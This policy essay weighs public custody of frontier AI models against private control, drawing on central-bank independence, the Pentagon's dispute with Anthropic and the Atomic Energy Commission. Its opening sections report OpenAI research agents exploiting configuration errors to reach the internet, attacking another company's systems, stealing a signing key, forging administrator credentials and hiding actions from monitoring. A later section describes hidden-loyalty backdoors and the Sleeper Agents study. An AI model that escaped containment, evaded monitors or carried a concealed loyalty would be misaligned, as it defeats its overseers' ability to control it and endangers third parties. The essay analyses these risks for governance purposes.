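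In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, moved the work to environments without internet access and had teams of agents try to break out. The agents found new flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

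OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and when to restart. A custodian could have withheld the key or the chips until outsiders had tested the repairs. But a supervisor with the power to forbid a restart could have demanded the same tests, so custody would have added protection only if OpenAI had been willing to break the law. It's also unclear whether an outside test in August would have found the configuration error that caused trouble in September.

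### Holding a model without controlling it

Custody determines who may run a model, but it doesn't make the model behave as its holder intends. OpenAI already had the kind of control a custodian would want. It held the weights, ran the machines, and could stop the model without anyone's help. Its agents still attacked another company for three days, and OpenAI took another week to find out. A public laboratory that ran the same test in the same sandboxes would probably have had the same problem.

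Other measures address that problem more directly. OpenAI now requires staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. The company estimates that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it watches, and believes it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary tests, giving agents the instructions and software used in one of its products cut their tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier rate. A supervisor could require all of these measures without taking custody of models or computing power. But OpenAI's estimates come from looking back at an attack it already understood, so the measures may work less well against the next one.

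The incident also shows a danger for custodians who rely on keys. On 13 July agents stole the shared service's signing key and used it to forge an administrator's credentials. Six days later, agents running a different model found material left over from the first theft, forged new credentials and took control of a research cluster. A custodian that put its key servers on the same network could lose control of them in the same way. The custodian would need separate machines, preferably with different software. OpenAI concluded that safeguards must be independent of one another, and a switch run by a separate public body would be one way to achieve that.

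### Which gains need custody

| Gain | What a strong supervisor could obtain | What custody could add |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model | A quick stop by any company that is able and willing to obey | A stop when the company refuses or has lost control |
| Less racing | The same tests and pauses for every domestic developer | An end to domestic rivalry, but only through a single project |
| Protection from theft | High security standards, inspections and government help | Fewer places to attack, if developers keep no copies |
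| Seeing what developers build | Inspectors, incident reports and copies of the logs | Records that do not depend on the company |

Only two of these gains strictly require custody. One is the ability to stop a model against the developer's will, which requires control of the chips or a key but not a public laboratory. The other is an end to domestic rivalry, which requires the most centralised form of custody and might speed up the race with China. Without custody, a strong supervisor could still achieve most of the security improvements and get nearly all of the information, if it could hire people with the expertise to understand it.

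## The danger of control concentrated in the state

The safety gains that require custody come from moving power to the state, and the main argument against custody is about what officials might do with that power:

1. Custody removes rival holders of frontier AI.
2. Whoever holds the only frontier systems has less need of other people's cooperation.
3. A state already has armed forces, police and the power to make law.
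4. Custody therefore makes it more likely that a few officials will seize power, or make themselves impossible to remove.

Public custody could be dangerous even if a careful government set up the custodian, because that government could later lose an election to a reckless one.

Some people would object even to a custodian that never misused its power. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. A population that depends on one body's goodwill for its most important technology would be in a milder version of the same position.

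### How a single project would concentrate power

Davidson and Hadshar describe three ways merging the West's frontier developers would concentrate power. The merged project would have no competitors, the public would have less access to advanced AI, and the project would be closer to the government.

Without competitors, the project would have more chips, staff and money than any single developer has now. It would also lose the outsiders best able to catch it misbehaving. Google's engineers now have the skill to notice if an OpenAI model secretly favours OpenAI, and Google has a commercial reason to publicise it.

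The public would have less access to good models under a project with no rivals, which could keep its best model to itself for a year. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good models soon and at an affordable price. Davidson and Hadshar have in mind future systems that could do far more for people than today's chatbots, so without access to them the public would be much weaker than the project's managers.

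The government would be closer to a single project than to five companies, partly because the president can't follow five companies as closely as one. A single project would get more of his attention and more of the state's other resources, but it would also be less able to act independently of him.

Davidson and Hadshar find the overall effect of centralisation very unclear, but their best guess is that it is "probably net bad". They weigh the small gain from less racing against the danger that a coup could lead to a permanent dictatorship. They accept that power might become very concentrated even with several projects, in which case merging them would do less additional harm.

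Whether a single project is worth having depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose it cut the chance of an AI disaster from 5% to 3% but raised the chance of a seizure of power from 1% to 2%. The project would be worth having only if a seizure of power were less than twice as bad as an AI disaster. If it instead raised the chance of a seizure to 5%, the seizure would have to be less than half as bad.

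Other forms of custody would leave more rivals in place. If each developer kept a share of the key to its own model, as described earlier, several companies would still have models and staff who understood them. Officials could still abuse their veto, for example by renewing a friendly company's key every day and finding safety reasons to refuse a critic's. That would be serious, but it would give them much less power than running the models themselves.

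No national custodian could remove foreign developers or open-weight models, so citizens and opposition parties would still have AI a few months behind the frontier. That might be good enough in an ordinary year, but not if models were improving so fast that a few months made a huge difference.

### Why rulers need other people

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going.

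Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by replacing the people who might refuse. They describe three routes to a seizure of power:

- A leader could have AI systems built to obey him personally. Military drones might follow the president's orders even when those orders were illegal.
- Somebody could give AI systems a hidden loyalty. The systems would behave normally in tests and in daily use, then help one person take power when the chance came.
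- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems, and use them to plan a coup, break into computers or design weapons before anyone else could respond.

A single public project would make exclusive access much easier, since no other developer in the country would have a comparable model. A president could also demand loyalty more easily, because he would have to win over or replace the managers of one organisation instead of several.

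Hidden loyalties could arise under private or public control. Researchers have already built harmless versions of them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A model with a hidden loyalty might also pass that loyalty on to the next one if developers used it in training. Under a public monopoly, fewer independent experts would be looking for hidden loyalties. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless other risks make it necessary, and to build safeguards against a coup into any central project.

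Models can't yet replace an army, because that would take large numbers of reliable robots or drones and technicians to maintain them. Someone plotting a coup would also need AI systems that did what he wanted, and the behavior of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that even their developer couldn't count on this. This unreliability gives some protection against a coup, but safety research aims to remove it.

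Staying in power illegitimately may require less. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 people, and still relied on informers. Suppose a government wanted a model with 100 billion weights to read 5,000 words a day (about 7,000 tokens) from each of 340 million people. Reading one token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and an H100 chip can do about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day:

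Chips needed = (3.4 × 10⁸ × 7,000 × 2 × 10¹¹) ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 14,000

This is less than a tenth of the 145,000-chip cluster described earlier. The government would still have to obtain the messages and decide what to do about the people the model flagged, but it wouldn't need an officer to read each message.

A government wouldn't need custody of a frontier model to conduct mass surveillance, because it could download an open-weight one. Custody therefore adds less to the danger of mass surveillance than to dangers that require the best models, such as breaking into the well-defended computers of a court or an opposition party.

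### The state's existing power

States already have force and law, which makes the argument both stronger and weaker. A company that wanted to seize power would need an army, whereas a president already commands one. But a president willing to break the law could also send soldiers to a private data centre, so keeping models in private hands doesn't put them out of his reach.

If a private company owns the models, the president has to threaten the company or take its property to control them, and the company can sue, complain to the newspapers and warn its customers. If a public body already holds the models, he may only need to give an instruction. The extra danger from public custody depends on how much protection private ownership provides, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is the best evidence so far.

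### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov, and in July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million. The terms of use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision.

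That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. The company thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

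According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides therefore disagreed less about these uses than about who should set the limits. They could still disagree about what "lawful" allowed. For example, American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine such data into a detailed record of a person's life.

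On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei that the Pentagon had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it didn't, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The court later observed that he had threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger and as essential to national security.

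Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and wrote that decisions about how the military fights belonged to him and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He issued a formal order on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work.

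Anthropic sued in California and Washington, because the government had relied on two different laws.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
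| Effect | Wider bans and this designation are unlawful | The Pentagon can remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |
| Position in November 2026 | The court had issued a permanent injunction | Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a hearing. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The memorandum relied on a claim that Anthropic kept secret access to Claude after delivery, but the government later abandoned that claim. According to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), Lin also refused to delay her order even briefly.

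The Washington appeals court reached a different result mainly because its statute was broader. The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude not to do certain tasks counted as manipulation. It accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but thought the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" covers only hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could now use the law against any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

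The courts also disagree about motive. Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, whereas the Washington majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute. The majority's decision limits what a company can safely refuse, since even a software supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying might now qualify as a risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases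 since 2018. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude was still in force at the time.

Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it could afford the fight. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November, about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. A company that depended on military contracts might have given in.

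### Who could refuse under public custody

Anthropic's refusal was weaker than it looked, and it had an effect because the Pentagon wanted permission. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the two restrictions were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon was using Claude Gov. Claude's training might have made it refuse some requests, but officials could have broken the contract without Anthropic knowing.

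If a public body had held Claude, the Pentagon would have asked the custodian instead. Its staff could refuse or resign, its director could say no, and Congress could ban the use or withhold funding. A court could rule the use illegal if someone sued.

Officials do sometimes refuse. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, would not certify part of a secret surveillance programme as lawful. President George W. Bush renewed it anyway, but agreed to changes when Comey and the head of the FBI prepared to resign. The programme had already been running for more than two years, and the public learned about it only in December 2005. By contrast, newspapers reported Anthropic's dispute within weeks.

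A president who can replace officials can keep doing so until one agrees. If each candidate has an 80% chance of refusing, he would need to try five on average. Fixed terms and limits on removal would make this harder.

A public official would have less legal protection than Anthropic had. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. If Amodei had run a public laboratory, Hegseth could have dismissed him over his emails about surveillance, subject to any job protection Congress had provided. People who suspected the government of watching them would struggle to sue in his place. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government would intercept their messages.

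Private companies also have allies who are free to speak. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting the company from retired military officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and, in a personal capacity, employees of OpenAI and Google. A public laboratory with no competitors would have no employees of rival laboratories to defend it, and secrecy rules might stop its own staff from explaining a similar dispute.

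The danger would depend heavily on the custodian's design. If running a model required both the public body's key and the developer's, Anthropic could still refuse, and could enforce its refusal better than it could under its contract. If the public body had its own copy of the weights, officials could retrain Claude to drop its refusals without asking anyone outside the government.

### Should a democracy rely on a company's refusal?

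Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, supports the Pentagon. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. An army can't plan an operation around a tool that its maker may restrict.

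There is also a democratic objection, because voters chose the president and Congress but nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei. Most people who liked his two refusals would probably object if he refused to let the government use Claude to investigate tax evasion by AI companies. The Cairo Review predicts that the state's position will harden once a model becomes strategically indispensable, which seems right whichever party is in power.

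A company's refusal is also a poor way to stop the government from using AI for a particular purpose, because the government needs only one willing supplier. If each of five developers independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse would be about 3%. Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

The refusal did some good even though the Pentagon could go elsewhere. It made the disagreement public before the government had what it wanted, gave two courts a reason to examine the government's conduct, and put the officials' emails on record. A democracy shouldn't rely on a company's willingness to refuse to prevent mass surveillance, and Congress could forbid it more clearly. Until Congress does, a custodian that took away the company's ability to refuse would remove one of the few protections that had worked, if only for a while.

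### The power of private holders

Critics of state control can understate the risks of private control. The leaders of AI companies may be harder to remove than a president. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days of his dismissal. Most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

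A company could also try to seize power itself. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) lists three main threats, which are a private group that builds its own AI-controlled armed force, a military coup, and an elected leader who uses AI to dismantle the checks on him. A chief executive might not need his own army if he could hide a loyalty to himself in a model that the Pentagon then bought. The government would be more likely to catch this if it could examine the weights and training records, which is an argument for strong inspection and possibly for custody.

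The state can police companies, but no domestic body can police the state in the same way. If OpenAI's managers built an illegal weapon, the government could arrest them, whereas if the government built one, the courts would have to rely on other officials to enforce their orders. This is a good reason to fear public custody more than private control, as long as companies remain weaker than the state. The reason would be much weaker if a company's AI could defeat the police, and a government might then need powerful models of its own.

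### The market-liberal objection

Market liberals, who generally trust competition more than government planning, object to public custody even if nobody attempts a coup. Adam Thierer makes this case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He treats public ownership, equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships as versions of the same mistake, because all three assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

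Thierer argues that nobody knows in advance which designs, products or prices will be best, and that competing companies find out by trying them. If the government controls AI, officials have to decide which companies to support and which technical methods to develop, and they lose the information that failed attempts would have provided. He also fears for free speech, since people increasingly use AI to find information and write. A government that held the leading models could influence what the models produce about it.

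This view has some historical support. The US government took over the telephone network in August 1918, raised long-distance charges and returned it to its owners a year later. But the government also funded the early internet, so its involvement doesn't always prevent innovation.

The case for markets is strongest when mistakes are small and people can learn from them. A bad chatbot loses customers, but a model that helps somebody start a pandemic harms people who never chose to use it. Thierer accepts generally applicable regulation and broad taxes but objects to political control of particular companies and technologies. A public body that could only stop dangerous models would interfere much less with the market than a national laboratory. It would still have to resist companies that lobbied it to stop their rivals.

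### Three worlds compared

Control of frontier AI could belong to several private holders, one public holder or several public holders. The last group might include laboratories under different agencies, key holders appointed by different branches of government, or the member states of an international project.

| | Several private holders | One public holder | Several public holders |
|---|---|---|---|
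| Who can refuse a president's demand? | Each company, for its own model | The holder's officials, until he replaces them | Each holder, if he doesn't control its appointments |
| Who can stop a holder from abusing its model? | The government; rivals can expose the abuse | Courts and the legislature, if officials obey them | Other holders, as well as courts and the legislature |
| Who else has comparable AI? | Rival companies | Nobody in the country | The other holders, if each has its own model |
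| What can voters do? | Elect a government that regulates the companies | Replace the government that oversees the holder | Replace some or all of the governments involved |
| Most likely way for the checks to fail | The companies collude, or the government pressures each in turn | One leader captures the holder | One leader captures them all, or their vetoes block useful work |

Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of coming under the control of somebody who would abuse its model. With one holder, the chance of abuse is 10%, and nobody else in the country could match the abuser's AI. With three independent holders, the chance that at least one of their models is abused is 27%, but the chance that all three are is 0.1%. More holders are therefore worse if one model is enough to cause a catastrophe, but better if the main fear is that somebody will dominate everyone else.

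If the three instead shared one key and all had to agree, any one of them could block a good use as well as a bad one. Either arrangement protects the public only if the holders are independent, and three agencies under the same president would not be independent.

Several public holders would probably be the hardest for one leader to capture, as long as different people appointed them. But separate public laboratories could bring back the rivalry that a single project was meant to end. The United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore, in 1952, partly to give Los Alamos competition. Although both laboratories answered to the same government, they competed fiercely to design better bombs.

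## Whether a public custodian can be kept independent and accountable

A public custodian would be less dangerous if no single leader could dismiss its officials or redirect its models at will. Central banks get this protection mainly from fixed terms, limits on removal, their own income, a narrow goal and published decisions. An AI custodian could easily copy some of these, but in the United States it probably couldn't copy the limits on removal, and the other protections are much weaker without them.

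| Protection | How the Fed has it | Could an AI custodian have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Governors serve staggered 14-year terms | Yes, but they mean little if the president can dismiss members early |
| Limits on removal | The president needs a cause and must let the governor answer it | Probably not in the United States; yes under a treaty |
| Own income | Interest on the bonds it holds | Yes, from fees, if it holds keys and not a large cluster |
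| Narrow goal | Stable prices and maximum employment | Only if its job is narrow |
| Published decisions | Votes the same day, minutes three weeks later | Mostly, though it would have to delay or withhold some reasons |

Suppose a custodian had five members with ten-year terms, with one term ending every two years. A president who served four years would normally fill two seats, so he couldn't appoint a majority before the next election. But if he could dismiss members at will, he could remove all five on his first day.

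Funding is easier to arrange. A fee of 0.2% on a company with $50 billion in annual sales would raise $100 million, ten times what the US government's AI testing centre receives. In 2024 the Supreme Court allowed a similar arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its budget from the Fed instead of asking Congress for money each year. But a custodian funded by such fees would earn more as the industry sold more, which would give it a reason to approve products. If it also owned a frontier cluster, it would need billions of dollars and would have to sell computing time or ask Congress for money.

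A custodian could publish how each member voted on every request to unlock a model. It would sometimes have to delay publishing its reasons, for example until the maker of some widely used software had repaired a flaw that a model had found. The government might never disclose how a spy agency used a model, which is what the public would most need to know.

The bond market, as well as the law, helps protect the Fed's independence. If investors think a president is about to take control of interest rates, they may expect more inflation and sell government bonds, which raises the government's borrowing costs within hours. Investors would have little reason to punish a president who quietly took control of an AI custodian. AI companies' share prices might even rise if the president seemed likely to approve more models.

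### Tucker's tests for delegation

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a legislature may hand a decision to people whom voters can't remove. He doesn't think expertise is a good enough reason, because experts can give ministers public advice and let the ministers decide. A better reason is that politicians can't keep a promise the public wants them to keep, as with low inflation. Even then, Tucker would allow independence only under further conditions:

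- The legislature can state the goal clearly enough for the public to monitor whether the body meets it.
- Society's preferences about the goal are fairly settled.
- The body has tools that people can reasonably expect to work, and experts outside it can criticise how it uses them.
- It doesn't have to make big choices about society's values, or about who gains and who loses.
- The legislature is able to oversee it.

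Tucker was writing about central banks and regulators, not AI, but his tests give quite different answers for different kinds of AI custodian.

A government may promise to keep a dangerous model locked until defenders are ready for it, then want to release it when a rival country catches up or an election approaches. Developers who expect the government to give in will prepare for the release, and defenders may not get the time they were counting on.

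Setting the custodian's goal is harder, and "keep AI safe" would fail because there is no agreed measure of safety. Tucker had a similar problem with financial stability. He wanted politicians to set a standard of resilience that outsiders can check even in years without a crisis, such as how bad a shock the banks should be able to survive. An AI equivalent might forbid anyone to run a model above a stated level of hacking ability unless its weights had level 4 security and its safeguards had survived 1,000 hours of attack by outside testers. The public could monitor compliance, but the standard would go out of date quickly and politicians would have to keep revising it.

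A national laboratory would have to make the most value judgments. It would have to decide whether hospitals, the army or small businesses got its best model first, and perhaps how fast AI should replace workers. Under Tucker's tests, elected politicians should make those choices. A body that only held a key and applied a published standard would face fewer such choices, although refusing a model worth billions of dollars would still create winners and losers.

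Distillation and open-weight models also make it doubtful that the tools would work. Many outside experts work for the developers, and under a single project most would work for the custodian.

Tucker wants the law to settle in advance what happens when an independent body reaches the limits of its powers in an emergency. This matters even more for AI, because an emergency could be over before a legislature met. One solution would be to let the custodian stop a model on its own authority but require a legislative vote before anyone used a model in a way the law hadn't foreseen.

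He also warns against giving one body several missions unless they clearly belong together. A custodian that tested models, sold computing time, served the army and promoted the industry could excuse a failure at one job by pointing to its success at another.

### Whom the president can dismiss

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition. The law let him remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he didn't accuse them of any of these. On 29 June 2026, six of the Supreme Court's nine justices ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit was unconstitutional. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the unanimous 1935 decision that had upheld it.

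The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone else who uses that power must answer to him and he must be able to dismiss them at will. Executive power includes making binding rules, deciding cases within an agency and suing companies on the government's behalf. Dozens of agencies run by boards have similar limits on removal, and those limits are precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). No president before Trump had tried to take control of the agencies that regulate fields such as nuclear energy and product safety, according to the Associated Press's *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026).

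An AI custodian would almost certainly fall under this rule if it could forbid companies from running their models. The Supreme Court wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". Refusing a licence, withholding a key and ordering a company to stop a training run would all seem to count as executing a mandate in this way.

On the same day, the justices voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Fed, stay in office while she fights her dismissal. Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025 over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court held that he first had to explain the evidence to her and give her a chance to respond. It also held that Congress may protect the Fed's governors from dismissal at will. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the history of the First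 and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and kept outside the president's control. Congress later founded the Fed in the same tradition.

An AI custodian has no direct predecessor in the early republic. The closest was probably the board that checked the quality of the Mint's coins. Slaughter cited that board as an early example of independence, but the majority found that the president could dismiss its members at will.

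Congress couldn't solve the problem by giving the job to the Fed either. In a footnote, the majority in *Cook* declined to suggest that Congress could add regulatory powers "that are attenuated from monetary policy". Even if compute resembles base money in some ways, a court is unlikely to treat permission to train a model as monetary policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far and suggests that other agencies may need founding-era precedents to qualify. The exception is also contested. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two decisions, and the dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule.

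The majority in *Slaughter* left some room for other designs, although nobody has tested them for AI:

- Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work. Such a body could test models and audit a custodian, but it couldn't give orders to a company.
- The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect the judges of special courts such as the Tax Court. Congress could also use ordinary federal judges, who serve for life, to approve each government use of a model.
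- Some bodies that Congress charters have no executive power, and the Court's examples include the Boy Scouts of America. A chartered nonprofit could hold part of a key under a contract with a developer, and the president couldn't dismiss its directors. The argument would be weaker if a statute forced developers to sign.

Congress would also have to plan for a court striking down limits on the president's power to remove the custodian's members. Judges who strike down such limits usually leave the rest of the law in force, so the president could end up controlling a powerful custodian that Congress meant to be independent. Congress could provide that the custodian's powers end if its members lose their protection. But then a single lawsuit could end the scheme, and a developer that disliked custody would have good reason to bring one.

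Voting rules are safer when they are written into law. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. Suppose a custodian has five seats and needs four votes to unlock a model for a new use. If the president dismisses the two members from the other party, the remaining three can't unlock a model until the Senate confirms a replacement. If stopping a model also took four votes, they couldn't do that either. The law should therefore require many votes to unlock a model but only a few to stop one.

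A president could still do harm by leaving board seats empty. If every commercial model needed daily renewal from the board, he could threaten to shut down the industry by dismissing enough members. To prevent this, the law could let existing permissions continue while the board was short of members, but allow no new ones.

### Lisa Cook after the ruling

Trump kept trying to remove Cook after the Supreme Court's decision. He promised "appropriate action" the same day, according to The Korea Herald's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook*. The same article reports that his administration opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, in January and later dropped it. In October Trump set up a committee to report whether there was cause to dismiss Cook. It planned a closed four-hour hearing at the White House on 5 November, two days after the congressional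 elections, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*.

The administration later set a hearing for 14 December, and Cook's lawyer wrote that Cook would not attend unless the administration changed the procedure, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). The lawyer maintained that Cook had "no legal obligation" to appear, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*.

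So far the protection has worked. Cook was still in office in the autumn, and the Fed raised interest rates in September although Trump wanted them lower. But it took her a year and a Supreme Court case to keep her seat for now, and the Court did not decide whether the allegations would justify dismissal. An official at an AI custodian would have a weaker legal position and might have much less time to defend it. If the official refused to unlock a model, a replacement could unlock it the next day, and a ruling in the official's favour a year later wouldn't undo what the government had done with it.

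### The European Central Bank

The European Central Bank gets its independence from a treaty among the 27 members of the European Union. The treaty forbids the bank to take instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence it. The members can change these rules only if all 27 agree. The six people on the bank's executive board each serve a single eight-year term, so they have less reason to please the leaders who chose them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can dismiss them, at the request of the bank's own governing bodies.

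The heads of the euro countries' national central banks also help set interest rates, and EU law protects them from their own governments. In 2018 Latvia barred its central bank's governor from office during a bribery investigation. The Court of Justice annulled the ban a year later because Latvia had not produced enough evidence.

In another case, Slovenian police searched their country's central bank in July 2016 and seized documents and computers, including some that held ECB records. The Court did not rule that Slovenia had broken EU law until December 2020. If the police had taken unencrypted model weights, the government could have used them for more than four years before the ruling.

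A treaty makes an institution harder to capture, but also harder to correct. Congress can change the Fed's goal with an ordinary law, but no national parliament can change the ECB's, which is set by treaty. That may be acceptable for price stability, whose meaning changes little over decades. An AI treaty would need to protect the custodian's officials while letting members update its technical standards by vote.

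It would also need members willing to obey an international court. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1985, after Nicaragua sued it there, so it might not accept an AI court with power over its leading companies.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States once tried something close to full public custody of a dangerous technology. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned all the fissile material produced in the country (uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that made it, and had custody of the bombs. Its five members, with Lilienthal as chairman, took over from the army on 1 January 1947. As at the FTC, the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A joint committee of Congress oversaw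 their work.

| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1947 | The AEC takes over the material, the plants and the bombs |
| 1951 | Truman gives the Air Force nine bomb cores |
| 1954 | Companies may own reactors, and the AEC leases them fuel |
| 1964 | Companies may own the fuel as well |
| 1967 | The military gets custody of the last finished weapons |
| 1974 | Congress abolishes the AEC and separates regulation from promotion |

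The armed forces wanted the bombs from the beginning. In 1948 James Forrestal, the defence secretary, asked Truman to transfer them, arguing that divided control would cause delays in a war. Truman refused. But the act allowed the president to order the AEC to hand weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it. Truman used this power in April 1951, during the Korean War, to give nine bomb cores to the Air Force. Eisenhower transferred most of the stockpile during the 1950s, and Johnson transferred the rest in 1967.

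Changes in technology also weakened civilian custody. Early bombs had a removable core, so civilians could keep it while the Air Force kept the rest, much as a key holder could keep a key while a developer kept the encrypted weights. By the late 1950s engineers were sealing the core inside the weapon, so whoever held the weapon also held the core. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American weapons based with allies in Europe, which restored some central control.

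The commissioners' protected positions did not give them control over the largest decisions. In 1949 three of the five advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman ordered work to go ahead in January 1950. The Atomic Energy Commission made the country's nuclear weapons during a period when the stockpile grew from 13 in 1947 to more than 31,000 in 1967.

On the civilian side, the AEC gave up control partly because Congress had also told it to promote nuclear power. After 1954 it leased fuel to private reactors for a yearly charge, which it offered to waive for up to seven years for some early plants to encourage companies to build them. It supported the 1964 law that let companies own the fuel, and by 1973 it had stopped leasing fuel to power stations. The government kept its monopoly on enriching uranium, which was a better source of lasting control than owning the fuel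 because American reactors needed enriched uranium for each new load.

By the early 1970s many people doubted that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could judge the safety of an industry it was supposed to promote. A federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that the AEC was making a mockery of a new environmental law. In hearings that began in 1972, some of its own experts questioned its rules for cooling a reactor in an emergency. Congress split the AEC in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons production.

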